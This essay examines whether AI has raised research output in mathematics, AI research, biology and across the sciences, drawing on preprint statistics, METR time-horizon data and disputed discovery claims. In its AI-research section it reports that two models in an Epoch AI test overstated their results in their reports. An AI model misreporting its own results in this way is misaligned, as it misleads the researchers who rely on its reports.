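Many mathematicians doubt that a proof nobody understands adds much to knowledge. After the Navier–Stokes result, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published an open letter warning that AI companies could close off lines of inquiry by solving problems without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues signed the letter. Peter Woit, who teaches mathematics at Columbia University, argues in *Slopocalypse* that mathematicians earn credit for solving problems only because it is a proxy for new understanding, and that OpenAI pursued solutions rather than understanding.

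Many of the October papers are more than 100 pages long, and Hindustan Times expects mathematicians to need years to work out exactly what they contain. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* argues that mathematicians form new conjectures while struggling with old ones, so a machine that removes the struggle could use up good questions faster than anyone replaces them. The knowledge-growth equation would represent this as ideas getting harder to find.

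However, people have already built on some of the AI proofs. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026), human researchers adapted the method within a week to disprove another major conjecture. AI systems can build on such work too. One of the October papers proved a large part of what the Riemann hypothesis implies about the primes, and four other papers in the same release cite it. If AI can use proofs that no person has absorbed, slow human reading will limit human understanding much more than the number of new theorems.

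Ordinary mathematicians have also taken up AI quickly. Abrishami (2026), in *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, found that the share of preprints (papers posted before formal review) acknowledging AI rose from 4% in April to 25% in August. In 6% of preprints, the authors credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Part of the increase may come from authors becoming more willing to admit using AI, and some of them used it only for help with writing. The 6% figure is therefore a better measure of AI's role in the research itself, though it dates from before the largest results.

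For routine work, the gain is mostly speed. Abhishek Saha, a mathematician at Queen Mary University of London, said he used GPT-5.5 Pro to do in one day what would previously have taken weeks. If a task that took three weeks (15 working days) now takes one day, it is 15 times as fast. But by Amdahl's law, the mathematician's total output rises that much only if nearly all of the job was routine work.

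### AI research

AI has been applied to AI research more than to any other field, and models can now do much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) tracks models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In March 2025 it was about an hour. Public models now reach up to 27 hours, more than three working days, on a new set of harder tasks whose answers a program can check. METR finds that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold a year.

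A tenfold rise in time horizon means that AI can take on longer pieces of work without help, most of them programming. The models usually match or beat the skilled people whom METR tested on coding and optimization, and AI has clearly made such work faster. This doesn't amount to a tenfold rise in research output, because research also requires finding something worth programming, which is a different skill.

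In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested this skill directly. It asked models to invent an AI training method that worked as well as a recent human-invented one they had not seen, and let them run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of their ability to invent one.

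In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two research questions that human researchers had worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering on their own, but the original researchers rejected both of the resulting studies.

These tests were small, covering one training method and two research questions, and better models have since replaced the ones tested. But the results are consistent with Epoch AI's later trial on its own work, in which no model met the standard for an employee, and with the uneven success rates of OpenAI's agents. An agent that does the engineering can save a researcher weeks, but the researcher still has to choose the question and notice when the answer is wrong.

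If AI had already multiplied the output of AI research, AI should be improving faster than before, and there are hints that it is. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score of ability, and Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, higher than expected from the trend. They note recent discussion of AI's contribution to AI research but caution that this is only one model's score. The trend had already become steeper in late 2024, after developers began training models to reason at length before answering. People came up with that training method when AI agents could do very little research, so a steeper trend doesn't by itself show that AI systems doing research caused it.

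Effort in AI research has risen enormously and engineering has become much faster, but the evidence on output is still weak. A 30% or 50% increase in the rate of progress could easily go unnoticed in these data, though a rise to several times the earlier rate would be harder to miss.

### Biology

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that biologists use to edit genes. The agents worked a total of about 20,000 hours, roughly what one full-time researcher works in 11 years.

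Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, disputed that the discovery was new. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) reports his view that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had given the agents more guidance than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied in The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026) that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team has no access to them.

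The dispute affects what we can conclude about research output from this case. If the agents found the system independently, they did in a day what had taken a specialist team much longer, but the discovery was not new. If Anthropic's staff knew roughly where to look, the 20,000 hours overstate what the agents contributed, because choosing a promising place to search may be the harder part of the work. Either way, AI made the search very fast. As of early October, nobody knew what the enzymes do, and finding out takes laboratory work that the agents could not do.

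Routine use of AI has spread widely. Nature's *Staggering 90% of biomedical papers now show signs of AI help* (2026) gives that figure for papers published in December 2025. In *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools*, Abrishami found that 17% of biology preprints acknowledge using a language model, nearly as many as acknowledge specialized tools such as AlphaFold. The two figures cover different papers, but a gap that large suggests many authors don't mention the help they get, perhaps because it is only with their prose. Bogaart and colleagues list reviewing literature, writing and coding among the main uses. These uses save time on desk work, but their spread is weak evidence about whether biologists are discovering more.

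### Papers across the sciences

If the number of papers measured research output, AI would have raised output across much of science. arXiv, where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post preprints, received 9,869 submissions in September 2016 and 20,569 in September 2024 (The Insider, 2026), which is growth of about 10% a year. Submissions were 26,646 in September 2025, according to RMF24's *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?* (2026), a Polish news report, and rose to 40,363 in September 2026. Growth in that last year was 51%, and the September 2026 total was about 1.6 times what the earlier trend would have given.

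Even taken at face value, this increase is well short of a jump, and much of it isn't new knowledge. arXiv's artificial intelligence section grew more than sixfold in two years, and the archive's volunteer moderators complain of thin papers on narrow topics, single studies split into several papers, and dense text written by language models. Since October 1, arXiv has accepted no more than two submissions a month from each author. Its managers explain that AI has removed the practical limit on how many papers one person can write. The number of papers used to be a rough measure of work done because each took so long to write, but it no longer is.

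A much larger study, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), covers the period before most of this growth. It used a language model to identify research that relied on AI among 41.3 million natural science papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations and began leading research projects 1.4 years earlier. But the range of topics that scientists studied shrank by 4.6%, and their engagement with one another's work fell by 22%.

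AI may not have caused the threefold difference. Ambitious scientists with good funding probably take up new tools sooner, and they would have published more anyway. Also, most of the AI in the study is an older kind designed to find patterns in one type of data, not the language models that would make up a research workforce.

The narrowing matters more for the argument about a jump. AI helps most where large data sets already exist, so it draws scientists towards the same data-rich topics. Each scientist can then write more papers, but the field learns less from each paper. The knowledge-growth equation represents this duplicated effort as a lower λ. A fall of 4.6% is small, but it comes from people who were free to choose their own topics, and millions of copies of a few models might concentrate on the same topics much more.

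### Slow experiments and missing checks

Bottleneck models predict that AI will raise output most in fields where research is nearly all thinking and least where it has to wait for experiments. The record fits this fairly well. Output has jumped in mathematics, and Defector reports a series of major results in theoretical computer science, which is also pure deduction. In biology, AI has sped up searches and writing.

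Other cases fit less well. In Epoch AI's test of inventing a training method, the models could run experiments but lacked a good enough idea. Theoretical physics needs no laboratory until someone has a theory to test, yet Defector reports that one OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens, equivalent to about 1,700 working days at human thinking speed, without arriving at a realistic quantum theory of gravity. A single failure at one of the hardest problems in science proves little, but similarly famous problems in mathematics were solved within months.

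Mathematics has an easy and reliable way to tell whether an answer is right, which these cases lack. A developer can train a model on proofs that a computer has checked, then run it thousands of times on one problem and discard every attempt that fails. There is no comparable test for a theory of gravity or the choice of a research question. Yudkowsky, whom thezvi quotes on the Riemann hypothesis, expects the methods behind that proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. The success of Anthropic's models at speeding up a small training program supports him, because each attempt can be scored by timing it. But the tests of open-ended research suggest that much of AI development isn't yet so easy to score.

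In the laboratory sciences, the two explanations are mostly equivalent, since biologists check ideas by experiment. They differ for fields such as history and much of economic theory, which need few experiments but have no equivalent of Lean for checking arguments. If slow experiments are the main obstacle, those fields should follow mathematics quickly. If the main obstacle is recognizing a good answer, a large AI workforce would produce many plausible arguments that people would have to sort through, as arXiv's moderators are already doing.

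Medicine can't yet provide a fair test of either view, because any drug that 2026 models help design will spend years in human trials before anyone knows whether it works.
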